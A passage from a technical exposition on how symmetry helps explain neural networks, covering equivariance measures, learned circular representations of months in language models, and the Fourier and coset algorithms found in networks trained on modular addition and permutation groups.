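so the weight between two neurons depends only on their relative orientation. Olah and colleagues show this for four early curve detectors, 90 degrees apart, that feed four later ones. The early detector with the same orientation excites a later detector, and the one with the opposite orientation inhibits it. With the weights simplified to 1, $-1$ and 0, the connections are

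$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1&0\\0&1&0&-1\\-1&0&1&0\\0&-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the early activations are $(3,1,2,0)$, the later ones are $(1,1,0,0)$ after the ReLU. Rotating the image by 90 degrees shifts the early activations by one place to $(0,3,1,2)$, and the later ones shift the same way, to $(0,1,1,0)$. Repeating weights therefore pass equivariance from one layer to the next.

These symmetries also shorten the explanation, because the first row of the matrix determines the other three. A reader has to understand 4 connections instead of 16, or 10 instead of 100 for two families of ten. In the real network, each connection is a small grid of weights that rotates along with the neurons. Mirrored weights can also make a neuron respond to an object whichever way it faces. For example, InceptionV1 combines detectors of left-facing and right-facing dog heads into one that responds to both.

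The pattern is only approximate. Some families have holes where a rotated copy is missing, and Olah and colleagues chose their curve detectors because the weights between them were unusually clean. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes its families as ad hoc groupings made by humans. Before extending an explanation of one connection to the others, one therefore has to check that they follow the pattern. To test whether the families were real, Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half the neurons had to have 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly, since they had not tuned it, but it learned counterparts of several of InceptionV1's rotated families, including the curve detectors.

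### How far a network departs from a symmetry

For continuous transformations such as rotation, one can measure equivariance without examining neurons. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, use a calculation with four steps:

1. Rotate the input by a small angle $t$.
2. Run the network on the rotated input.
3. If the output is itself an image, rotate it back by $t$. Class scores need no such correction, because they should stay the same.
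4. Subtract the output for the original input, divide by $t$, and let $t$ go to zero.

The result is the Lie derivative, the rate at which the output starts to depart from equivariance. The local equivariance error is the squared length of this derivative, divided by the number of outputs and averaged over the data.

For a function of two coordinates, rotation moves the point $(x,y)$ in the direction $(-y,x)$, so the Lie derivative is

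$$-y\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}+x\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}.$$

For $f=x^2+y^2$ this is $-2xy+2xy=0$ everywhere, so the function is exactly invariant. For $f=x^2+2y^2$ it is $2xy$, and the error averaged over the unit circle is $\tfrac12$.

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule, which makes it possible to assign the error to layers. If a layer $h$ feeds the rest of the network $f$, then

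$$\mathcal L(f\circ h)(x)=(\mathcal Lf)(h(x))+J_f\,(\mathcal Lh)(x),$$

where $J_f$ is the Jacobian of $f$ at $h(x)$. Each layer contributes its own error, which the later layers amplify or weaken. Contributions from different layers can cancel, so their sizes need not add up to the total.

Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error to aliasing, which happens when a grid of pixels is too coarse for a pattern. Take a row of 8 pixels and a wave with 3 cycles across the row. Squaring each pixel's value creates a wave with 6 cycles, which has the same values at the 8 pixel positions as a wave with 2 cycles. If the 6-cycle wave moves slightly to the right, the 2-cycle wave moves three times as far to the left. An activation function that acts on each pixel separately can therefore break equivariance to small shifts, even in a convolutional network.

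In a comparison of hundreds of pretrained image classifiers, larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture, and vision transformers were often more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks. On 100 test images, each layer of a ResNet-50 contributed almost the same share of the equivariance error for rotation and scaling as for shifts. This suggests a common cause, which could be aliasing, since it affects all these transformations.

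The comparison doesn't show that equivariance makes a model accurate, because more data or better training could improve both. A low equivariance error also doesn't by itself show that a model is good, since a classifier that gives every image the same scores has an error of zero. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* therefore proposes measures of invariance that are separate from accuracy. Researchers have since used the local equivariance error for other purposes, such as evaluating networks that should work at any sampling frequency (*Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network*, 2025).

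### Finding a symmetry that nobody specified

To compute a Lie derivative, one has to choose the transformation first. LieGG, a method that Moskalev and co-authors published in 2022, instead searches a trained network for transformations that leave its output unchanged. The idea is to treat the generator as an unknown matrix $A$, which moves each input $x$ in the direction $Ax$. The function is invariant if its gradient is perpendicular to this direction at every input:

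$$\nabla f(x)\cdot Ax=0.$$

The loss gradient satisfies the same condition for parameter symmetries, with weights in place of inputs. The condition is linear in the entries of $A$, so each data point gives one linear equation.

Suppose that a network has learned $f(x,y)=x^2+y^2$, whose gradient is $(2x,2y)$. With $A=\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}$, the equation is

$$2x(ax+by)+2y(cx+dy)=0.$$

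- The point $(1,0)$ gives $2a=0$.
- The point $(0,1)$ gives $2d=0$.
- The point $(1,1)$ gives $2(a+b+c+d)=0$, so $b=-c$.

Up to a factor, the only solution is $A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$, the generator of rotation. If the network had learned $x^2+2y^2$ instead, the same procedure would give $a=d=0$ and $b=-2c$. This generator moves each point around an ellipse. A test for ordinary rotation would miss this symmetry.

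A real network satisfies the equations only approximately, so one uses a singular value decomposition to find the matrix $A$ of fixed norm that violates them least. The smallest singular value measures the remaining violation. This value is proportional to the scale of the network's output, so one has to normalise it before comparing networks.

The number of unknowns grows quickly with image size. For images of $28\times28$ pixels, a general $A$ has $784^2$ entries, or about 615,000. One can restrict the search to transformations of the image plane, such as rotations, shifts and stretches, which need only a $3\times3$ matrix.

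Discrete symmetries have no generator, so the method can't find them. For example, reflections and quarter turns leave the function $x^4+y^4$ unchanged, but its equations force all four entries of $A$ to be zero. Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka (*LieAugmenter*, 2025) note that this limit applies to generator-based methods in general, including their own.

Poor coverage of the input space causes the opposite error. If all the data points lie on the $x$-axis, the equations for $x^2+y^2$ require only that $a=0$. The other three entries are free, so the method reports symmetries that the function doesn't have. Even with good coverage, the equations hold only where there are data. A digit classifier may ignore a tilt of a few degrees, but it should not ignore half a turn, which changes a 6 into a 9.

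Santos-Escriche and colleagues learn the generators while training the network, by transforming the training inputs and checking whether the labels still fit. This lets the symmetry depend on the task, since the same images may have different symmetries for different labels. A generator of zero changes nothing and always passes this check, so they penalise transformations that barely alter the input. They also favour sparse generators that differ from one another, to select a readable basis among the many that describe the same symmetry.

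### Why months lie on a circle

Language models represent some cyclic concepts as circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions and examined the activations each group reconstructs. In some groups, the days of the week or the months of the year formed a circle in calendar order.

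Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain such circles by a symmetry of the text. Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ near each other. The quantity

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

is positive if the words occur together more often than chance, and negative if they do so less often. Simple word embedding models such as word2vec, which assign one vector to each word, approximately learn vectors whose inner products match $M$.

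Suppose that each of the four seasons occurs near another mention of itself three times as often as chance, near its neighbours exactly as often as chance, and near the opposite season a third as often. The entries of $M$ are then 1, 0 and $-1$, and $M$ is the same matrix as in the example of the curve detectors. The vectors

$$(1,0),\quad(0,1),\quad(-1,0),\quad(0,-1)$$

have exactly these inner products, and they lie on a circle in seasonal order.

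The general argument requires only translation symmetry, which means that $M_{ij}$ depends on the distance between two words in the cycle and not on their position. Shifting all the months by one then leaves $M$ unchanged. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves, and month $m$ has the coordinates

$$r_k\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12},\qquad r_k\sin\frac{2\pi km}{12}\qquad(k=1,2,\ldots).$$

The radius $r_k$ depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. If co-occurrence falls smoothly, the wave with one cycle per year is the largest, so the two most important coordinates form a circle. The wave with two cycles per year bends the circle into a saddle shape in three dimensions. For a sequence that doesn't close, such as historical years, the theory predicts an open curve with ripples.

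Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The predicted shapes matched well for both months and years. The curve for years has kinks around the two world wars, where the many articles about those periods break the translation symmetry. The predicted absolute sizes of the waves were usually wrong, which they attribute to a simplifying assumption that all the eigenvalues of $M$ are positive.

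They also removed all the information about which months occur together by setting those entries of $M$ to zero. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle, because many other words also carry information about the time of year. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Adding only ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the circle, but adding number words was not. This is good evidence that the circle comes from a pattern across the vocabulary and not just from the names of the months.

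The proof for word2vec also depends on a conserved quantity of training. The model learns two matrices, $W$ for words and $W'$ for their contexts, and the loss depends only on $WW'^\top$. Replacing $W$ with $WA$ and $W'$ with $W'A^{-\top}$, for any invertible matrix $A$, preserves this product but can turn the circle into an ellipse. Karkada and colleagues assume that $W^\top W=W'^\top W'$ at the start of training. Gradient flow conserves the difference between the two sides, so they stay equal and the learned shape is the circle. The cyclic order of the months is the same for every $A$, so it is a safer finding than the exact shape.

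### Chords and stars

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory from cycles to other groups of transformations. In 371 chorales by Bach, they counted how often each of the 24 major and minor chords occurs near each of the others. These statistics barely change when both chords move up or down by the same interval, or when an inversion swaps major and minor. A model with both symmetries needs only 19 numbers instead of 300, and it explains 82% of the variation in the chord statistics. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. The theory predicts that the chord vectors form two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect.

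If a set of words has the symmetry of a sphere, the theory predicts that the main directions of variation in their embeddings are spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of sine and cosine waves. Storan and colleagues examined how language models represent 188 stars and constellations when the prompt asks about their positions in the sky. In five of seven models, the main directions of variation formed groups of spherical harmonics in the predicted order. This match is empirical, because the theorem covers word embeddings, not language model activations.

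Their evidence that the pattern comes from text is weaker. They found the pattern in four astronomy books, with a cosine similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled positions. But they selected these four from 24 books because the word statistics in these four correlated with positions in the sky, and that correlation is already most of the predicted pattern.

### Whether models compute with the circle

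A circle that word statistics can explain may play no part in the model's calculations. Engels and colleagues argued from intervention experiments that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do use their circles to answer questions about days and months. Networks trained only on modular addition also calculate with circles.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, reached a different conclusion for Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then later converts 14 to February. To show this, they copied part of the layer 18 activations from the month question into an ordinary addition problem. The model then answered 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Across all the month questions, it gave the expected sum, or the sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Copying activations the other way, from $6+8$ into a month question,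 produced February.

The same 28 neurons carry out the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They also use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12. The calendar circle appears where the model reads the month's name. The model calculates the answer at the end of the question, and a circle for the answer appears reliably there only from about layer 22, after the addition. The calendar circle is therefore a real regularity of the representation, but it led researchers to expect the wrong algorithm.

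Engels and colleagues reported that the weekday circle reflects continuous time, so a point between Monday and Tuesday might stand for late Monday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on three models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. Mentioning a clock time moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees along the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but pushing it off the circle changed the hour by one to two.

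When Gupta and colleagues moved an early activation steadily around the circle of days of the week, the model's behaviour stayed almost constant near each day and changed quickly in between. This is consistent with the theory of Karkada and colleagues, which assumes a symmetry only for shifts by whole days. The seven day names can lie on a circle even if the model has not learned a continuous rotation.

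### Conserved quantities of physical systems

A planet's angular momentum stays constant as it orbits the sun, just as balancedness stays constant along gradient flow. Sebastian Wetzel and co-authors showed in 2020 that a network can learn conserved quantities without being given their formulas. They used Siamese networks, which apply the same weights to two inputs and compare the outputs. The inputs are two snapshots of a moving body, each with its position and velocity, and the task is to decide whether they come from the same trajectory.

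If the shared network has only one output neuron, that neuron has to give nearly the same value all along a trajectory and different values on different trajectories. A conserved quantity does exactly this. For a body of mass 1 that moves in a plane, the angular momentum is

$$L=x\,v_y-y\,v_x.$$

A planet might have position $(2,0)$ and velocity $(0,3)$ at its closest point to the sun, and position $(-6,0)$ and velocity $(0,-1)$ at its farthest. In both cases $L=6$.

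Wetzel and co-authors recovered the formula by fitting the neuron's output with a polynomial in the inputs. For example, if the neuron computes $0.5L-3$, the fit gives coefficients of $0.5$ for $xv_y$ and $-0.5$ for $yv_x$, a constant of $-3$, and zero for all other products. The method also recovered invariants from special relativity and electromagnetism.

The neuron's task doesn't determine the scale or shape of its output, because $L^3$ distinguishes trajectories as well as $L$ does. A low-degree polynomial would not fit $L^3$. Wetzel's later work addresses this by comparing gradient directions. The gradient of $L^3$ is $3L^2$ times that of $L$, so the two gradients point the same way wherever $L$ is not zero.

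Energy is also constant along an orbit, and the neuron could encode energy or a mixture of the two. The resulting formula can therefore depend on the training trajectories. For instance, if all the orbits in a dataset had the same energy, the network could not use energy to distinguish them.

### Feature dictionaries for symmetric data

Sparse autoencoders with different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Erdogan and Lucic (2025) argue in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* that symmetric data make this ambiguity worse. A galaxy has the same shape however the telescope is turned, but most networks produce different activations for the rotated image. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can learn a separate direction for each orientation of one feature, or directions that mix several features and still reconstruct the activations well.

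Their alternative separates what an image contains from how it is oriented. The autoencoder learns to produce the same features for every rotated version of an image and to reconstruct the activations of one reference version. A separately trained matrix $M$ describes how a quarter turn changes the activations, so $M^p$ describes $p$ quarter turns. Each feature then needs one dictionary entry instead of four.

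This works only if a single matrix $M$ can describe the effect of a rotation on all images. Erdogan and Lucic tested this on several networks. The table gives the share of variation in the rotated activations that $M$ explains, next to the share explained by assuming that rotation leaves the activations unchanged.

| Images and network | With the matrix $M$ | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes, convolutional network | 0.993 | 0.176 |
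| Simple shapes, fully connected network | 0.998 | 0.668 |
| Simple shapes, vision transformer | 0.981 | 0.950 |
| Galaxies, convolutional network | 0.942 | 0.908 |
| Blood cells, vision transformer | 0.883 | 0.777 |

The assumption holds well, although three of the networks were already fairly insensitive to rotation, which left $M$ less to explain.

In artificial data with known features, the equivariant autoencoders recovered more of the true features than ordinary ones when there were many features, even though their reconstructions were worse. On galaxies and blood cells, their reconstructions were again generally worse, but simple classifiers identified the type of galaxy or cell more accurately using their features than using those of ordinary autoencoders. Erdogan and Lucic conclude that reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality, can be misleading.

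The comparison favours their method in two ways. They built the artificial data to follow their hypothesis exactly. Also, the type of a galaxy or cell doesn't depend on its orientation, so features that ignore orientation have an advantage whether or not the network itself uses them. The equivariant autoencoders also did better on the simple-shape tasks that depended on orientation, but restoring the orientation with $M^p$ requires knowing how far each image was turned, and an ordinary autoencoder doesn't receive that information.

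The method also requires researchers to specify the symmetry in advance, and the image experiments cover only quarter turns and flips. Within those limits, the method removes the duplicates that rotation creates, but different dictionaries can still fit the reference images equally well.

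## Networks trained on modular addition and other group operations

Symmetry has been more useful for explaining networks trained on modular addition than those trained on any other task. Addition modulo $p$ adds two numbers between 0 and $p-1$ and keeps the remainder after division by $p$. Modulo 5, for example, $3+4=2$, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2. The task has an exact symmetry, since raising either input by 1 moves the answer one place round the cycle of $p$ numbers. Its correct answers are also known. Photographs and text have only approximate symmetries, and nobody can write down the ideal algorithm for classifying a photograph.

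The network receives each number as a separate token, so nothing in its input shows that 4 comes after 3. It can still solve the task by turning numbers into angles. For $3+4$ modulo 5, with 72 degrees per unit, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The number 3 becomes 216 degrees and 4 becomes 288 degrees. Their cosines and sines are $(-0.809,\,-0.588)$ and $(0.309,\,-0.951)$.
2. The identities $\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$ and $\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$ give $(-0.809,\,0.588)$, which is the point at 144 degrees.
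3. Each possible answer $c$ gets a score, the cosine of the difference between 144 degrees and $72c$ degrees. The best fit is $c=2$.

The same calculation works with 144 degrees per unit, and adding the two sets of scores separates the right answer more clearly:

| Answer $c$ | 72 degrees per unit | 144 degrees per unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-0.81$ | 0.31 | $-0.5$ |
| 1 | 0.31 | $-0.81$ | $-0.5$ |
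| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | $-0.81$ | $-0.5$ |
| 4 | $-0.81$ | 0.31 | $-0.5$ |

Each frequency $k$ turns the number $n$ into the angle $w_kn$, where $w_k=2\pi k/p$ and $p$ is the modulus. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the logit for answer $c$ is a weighted sum of the terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.

### The algorithm inside a transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer they had trained on addition modulo 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Only six of the 56 available frequencies were significant in the number embeddings, and the later parts of the network used five of those six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

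One frequency would hardly be enough to distinguish so many numbers, because the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. With the five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.59.

The identities in step 2 require products, such as one cosine times another. Attention can compute products by multiplying an attention weight that depends on one token by a value vector that depends on another. The feed-forward neurons also approximate these products. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in each neuron's activity.

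The best evidence comes from ablations, experiments that delete part of a network's calculation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the logits was noise. These experiments show which frequencies the output depends on, but they reveal much less about how the network multiplies, and later work found more than one method.

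### Grokking

The transformer fitted its training pairs almost at once but failed on unseen pairs for thousands of epochs. Around epoch 10,000, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to look behind the jump. The restricted loss keeps only these frequencies in the logits, so it measures how good the Fourier algorithm already is. The excluded loss removes them and measures how well the network does on the training pairs without them, which it can only do by memorising. They divide training into three phases:

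- Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised. The excluded loss fell along with the training loss.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, the Fourier algorithm formed. The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, but accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised part, and the loss on unseen pairs dropped.

The jump therefore came well after the network had acquired the general solution. Their networks did not grok this task without weight decay or another form of regularisation. With enough training data, the test loss fell without a delay after the training loss. Both measures require the final network's frequencies, so one can compute them only after training, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when a jump will come.

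Grokking requires neither neural networks nor gradient descent. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar and Beaglehole report it in recursive feature machines, which learn features without either. The learned feature matrices have blocks with a repeating pattern, like that of the curve-detector weights in InceptionV1. The paper gives theoretical evidence that these machines also use the Fourier algorithm.

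### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two algorithms that use the same circle. The clock algorithm, described above, adds the two inputs' angles. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two inputs on the circle and doubles its angle.

Three pairs with the sum 2 modulo 5 show why doubling works:

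| Pair | Angle of midpoint | Doubled angle | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1+1$ | 72° | 144° | 1 |
| $0+2$ | 72° | 144° | 0.31 |
| $3+4$ | 252° | 504°, the same as 144° | 0.81 |

The midpoints all lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums cut the disc into slices. A ReLU layer can double an angle without multiplying its inputs, because $|z|=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ and $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. But a midpoint near the centre gives a weak signal, so the pizza's logits have an extra factor:

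$$\text{clock: }\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),\qquad\text{pizza: }\bigl|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)\bigr|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The two algorithms can be distinguished by testing whether the logit of the right answer depends on $a-b$, as it does under the pizza but not the clock. Zhong and colleagues divided the average spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same $a-b$ by their overall spread. A low ratio means that $a-b$ accounts for most of the variation. The ratio was 0.85 in an ordinary transformer and 0.17 in one with attention fixed to be constant. When they reduced the second network's embeddings to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula 75%.

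A second test compares the gradients of a logit with respect to the two input embeddings. The gradients are equal in the pizza algorithm, because only the sum of the embeddings matters, and generally differ in the clock algorithm. Their average cosine similarity was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention. Constant attention adds the two inputs with equal weight, which favours equal gradients, so this test is better at ruling out the clock than at confirming the pizza. Zhong and colleagues also treat the dependence on $a-b$ as decisive.

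The two algorithms can give identical answers, but their logits differ, so no parameter symmetry turns one into the other. They also differ in learned symmetry. Adding 1 to both $a$ and $c$ leaves the task and the clock's logits unchanged, but it alters the pizza's logits because $a-b$ changes. Networks compensate by using several circles, each weak on different pairs. The pizza network got 32.8% of the answers right with one circle and all of them with six.

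Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms. Networks tended to learn the clock when the share of ordinary attention was higher and the pizza when their layers were wider. Many networks fell into neither class. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy met the criterion for circular embeddings, and no more than 12% of those with two to four layers did. The criterion is strict because it requires each of the first four principal components to be almost a pure wave. Two circles of equal size could fail it, because principal component analysis may mix them. But some embeddings formed lines or other curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms behind them.

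### Permutations as matrices

Addition modulo $p$ is the operation of a cyclic group. Reorderings of objects also form a group, whose operation is doing one reordering after another. The order matters in this group. For example, swapping the first two of three objects and then the last two gives a different result from doing the same swaps in the opposite order.

If three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each of their six permutations corresponds to a movement of the triangle, which a $2\times2$ matrix describes. One is the identity, two are rotations by 120 degrees, and three are reflections. Multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. An assignment of matrices to group elements with this property is a representation of the group. It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations.

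The group of permutations of three objects has two other irreducible representations, both of which assign a single number to each permutation. One assigns 1 to every permutation. The other, the sign representation, assigns 1 to the identity and the rotations, and $-1$ to the reflections. For a cyclic group, each frequency $k$ gives a representation that maps the element $n$ to the rotation by $w_kn$.

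Given a representation of a group, candidate answers can be scored by the trace of a matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. In the triangle representation, the trace is 2 for the identity, $-1$ for the rotations and 0 for the reflections. To find the product of permutations $a$ and $b$, each candidate $c$ is scored by the trace of the matrix for $abc^{-1}$. Since $abc^{-1}$ is the identity only if $c=ab$, the right answer scores 2. Of the other five candidates, two score $-1$ and three score 0. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the Fourier algorithm is a special case of this method.

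### Three accounts of the same networks

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, propose that networks use this rule for any finite group. In their account, the embeddings store the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, the ReLU layer multiplies them, and the output layer takes the trace. Their main network had one hidden layer and learned to compose the 120 permutations of five objects. Its embeddings used only the sign representation and the standard representation, the four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Deleting the standard representation of $ab$ from the hidden layer raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

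Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They describe the neurons in terms of cosets. A subgroup is a set of permutations closed under composition, such as all those that leave object 1 in place. Composing each of them with one fixed permutation gives a coset, such as all those that send object 1 to place 3.

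A neuron can test membership in this coset. The product $\sigma\tau$, which applies $\tau$ first, sends 1 to 3 exactly when $\tau$ sends 1 to the place that $\sigma$ moves to 3. With the values $1,0,-1$ assigned to the three places, the left input adds the value of the place that $\sigma$ moves to 3, and the right input subtracts the value of the place to which $\tau$ sends 1.

- If both are place 2, the sum is $0-0=0$, and the product sends 1 to 3.
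- If $\sigma$ instead moves place 1 to 3, the sum is $1-0=1$. The neuron fires, so the product does not send 1 to 3.
- If $\sigma$ leaves place 3 alone, the sum is $-1$ and the ReLU hides the mismatch. A partner neuron with all signs reversed detects it.

In more than 200 networks trained on permutations of five or six objects, almost all the neurons took nearly constant values on the cosets of some subgroup. For most of these neurons, the variances within the cosets added up to less than a millionth of the neuron's total variance. A large enough set of such neurons rules out every wrong permutation.

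The logits cannot distinguish between these accounts. For permutations of three objects, suppose each candidate answer $c$ is scored by the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place. The right answer scores 3, two wrong answers score 0, and the other three score 1. Subtracting 1 from each score gives exactly the traces. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this connection, so a network that counts shared cosets produces the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues took as evidence for their algorithm.

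The hidden neurons are more informative. The representation account does not predict that their values are constant on cosets, and the coset account does not predict that each neuron uses a single irreducible representation. Under the coset account, a neuron's values could also be $2,1,0$, which add a constant to the triangle representation. Adding a constant to a neuron's left input and subtracting it from the right one is a parameter symmetry, and weight decay favours the values that sum to zero, which explains why the constant is absent. This argument doesn't cover the many subgroups that involve more than one non-constant representation.

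Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, combine the two accounts. The values $1,0,-1$ are the positions of the triangle's corners along some direction $\mathbf a$, up to scale. In general, each neuron belongs to a pair of vectors $\mathbf b,\mathbf b'$ from a set that the representation only permutes, as it permutes the corners. Its left, right and output weights are

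$$\mathbf b^\top\rho(x)\,\mathbf a,\qquad -\mathbf a^\top\rho(y)\,\mathbf b',\qquad -\mathbf b^\top\rho(z)\,\mathbf b'$$

for inputs $x,y$ and candidate answer $z$. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they use one irreducible representation and are also constant on cosets. The new claim is how the neurons fit together. There is one for every pair of vectors, and all of them share the same $\mathbf a$.

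With this arrangement, the logit depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the identity when $z=xy$. For the triangle, the logit is a constant minus 1.5 times the total distance that this permutation moves corners forwards along $\mathbf a$. With corners at $1,0,-1$, the right answer gets a logit of 2, two wrong answers get 0.5 and three get $-1$. The logits average 0 over the three reflections and $-1$ over the two rotations, which matches the traces, but each reflection's own logit differs from its trace. This difference may account for part of the variance that the traces left unexplained.

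### Turning an explanation into a proof

One can prove that a network for five objects is accurate by trying all 14,400 input pairs. Wu and colleagues reasoned that a correct explanation should allow a shorter proof. Their program works in three steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It computes how far the right answer leads the best wrong one. In the idealised network this lead is the same for every input pair, because the logit depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, so one pass through the network is enough.
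3. For each pair, it bounds the difference between the logits of the real and the idealised network. If this is smaller than the lead, the real network must also be right.

The program's running time grows with the square of the group's size, while the exhaustive check's grows with the cube. For five objects, the program took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for the exhaustive check. Among 100 trained networks, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45. For about half it guaranteed nothing, although all of them were accurate. On inspection, many of these did not fit the explanation, because the direction $\mathbf a$ varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. A similar program based on cosets alone never gave a bound above zero.

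A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, since it covers every input and the program cannot return a false guarantee. A bound of zero is much weaker evidence against one, because the coset account leaves some weights unspecified and the program must use worst-case values for them. Interventions, by contrast, can appear to support a wrong explanation. Stander and colleagues found that reversing the signs of both inputs changed nothing, reversing one destroyed accuracy, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, all as the coset account predicts. Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network for which that account cannot be correct.

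The coset values and the single representations are therefore well-established facts about the neurons. The combined account is the best-supported explanation of the whole computation, but only for about half the networks trained on one group. The exact symmetry in this explanation saves time, though only modestly here.

### Why training arrives at waves

Modular addition does not require circular representations. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) lists other valid ways to work out what time it will be five hours after 9 o'clock, such as counting up, subtracting 12 from 14, or remembering the answer. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Depen Morwani and co-authors explain why networks use circles in terms of the margin, which is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one for weights of a given size. Once a network classifies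 its training data correctly, a larger margin lowers the loss further. Because weight decay penalizes large weights, the network has to increase the margin by using the same amount of weight more effectively. According to Wu and colleagues, the theory shows that networks with one hidden layer and squared activations have the largest margin when they use the features that Chughtai and colleagues observed.

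In modular addition, each neuron does best with a single frequency. Suppose a neuron computes $(u(a)+v(b))^2$ and contributes to answer $c$ with weight $w(c)$, where $w$ has mean zero. Averaged over all pairs, the $u^2$ and $v^2$ terms contribute equally to right and wrong answers, which leaves twice the average of $u(a)\,v(b)\,w(a+b)$. When $u$, $v$ and $w$ are written as sums of waves, this average only combines parts that have the same frequency. If each function divides its squared size equally among $m$ frequencies, the average is $1/\sqrt m$ of its value with one frequency.

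This maximises the average lead, but the margin depends on the smallest lead. In the last column of the table for $3+4$, all frequencies have equal strength and every wrong answer has the same score, so the smallest lead equals the average and no other arrangement can give a larger margin. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the margin argument to sums of more than two numbers, and reports grokking on sums of two to five numbers.

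The calculation favours all 56 frequencies for $p=113$, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five. One reason may be that weight decay penalises squared weights. Doubling all the weights of a squaring neuron multiplies its output by eight but its squared weights by only four. One neuron with doubled weights therefore gives the same output as eight of the original neurons with half their total squared weight, which favours fewer frequencies. For a ReLU neuron without a bias, both factors are four, so this preference disappears.

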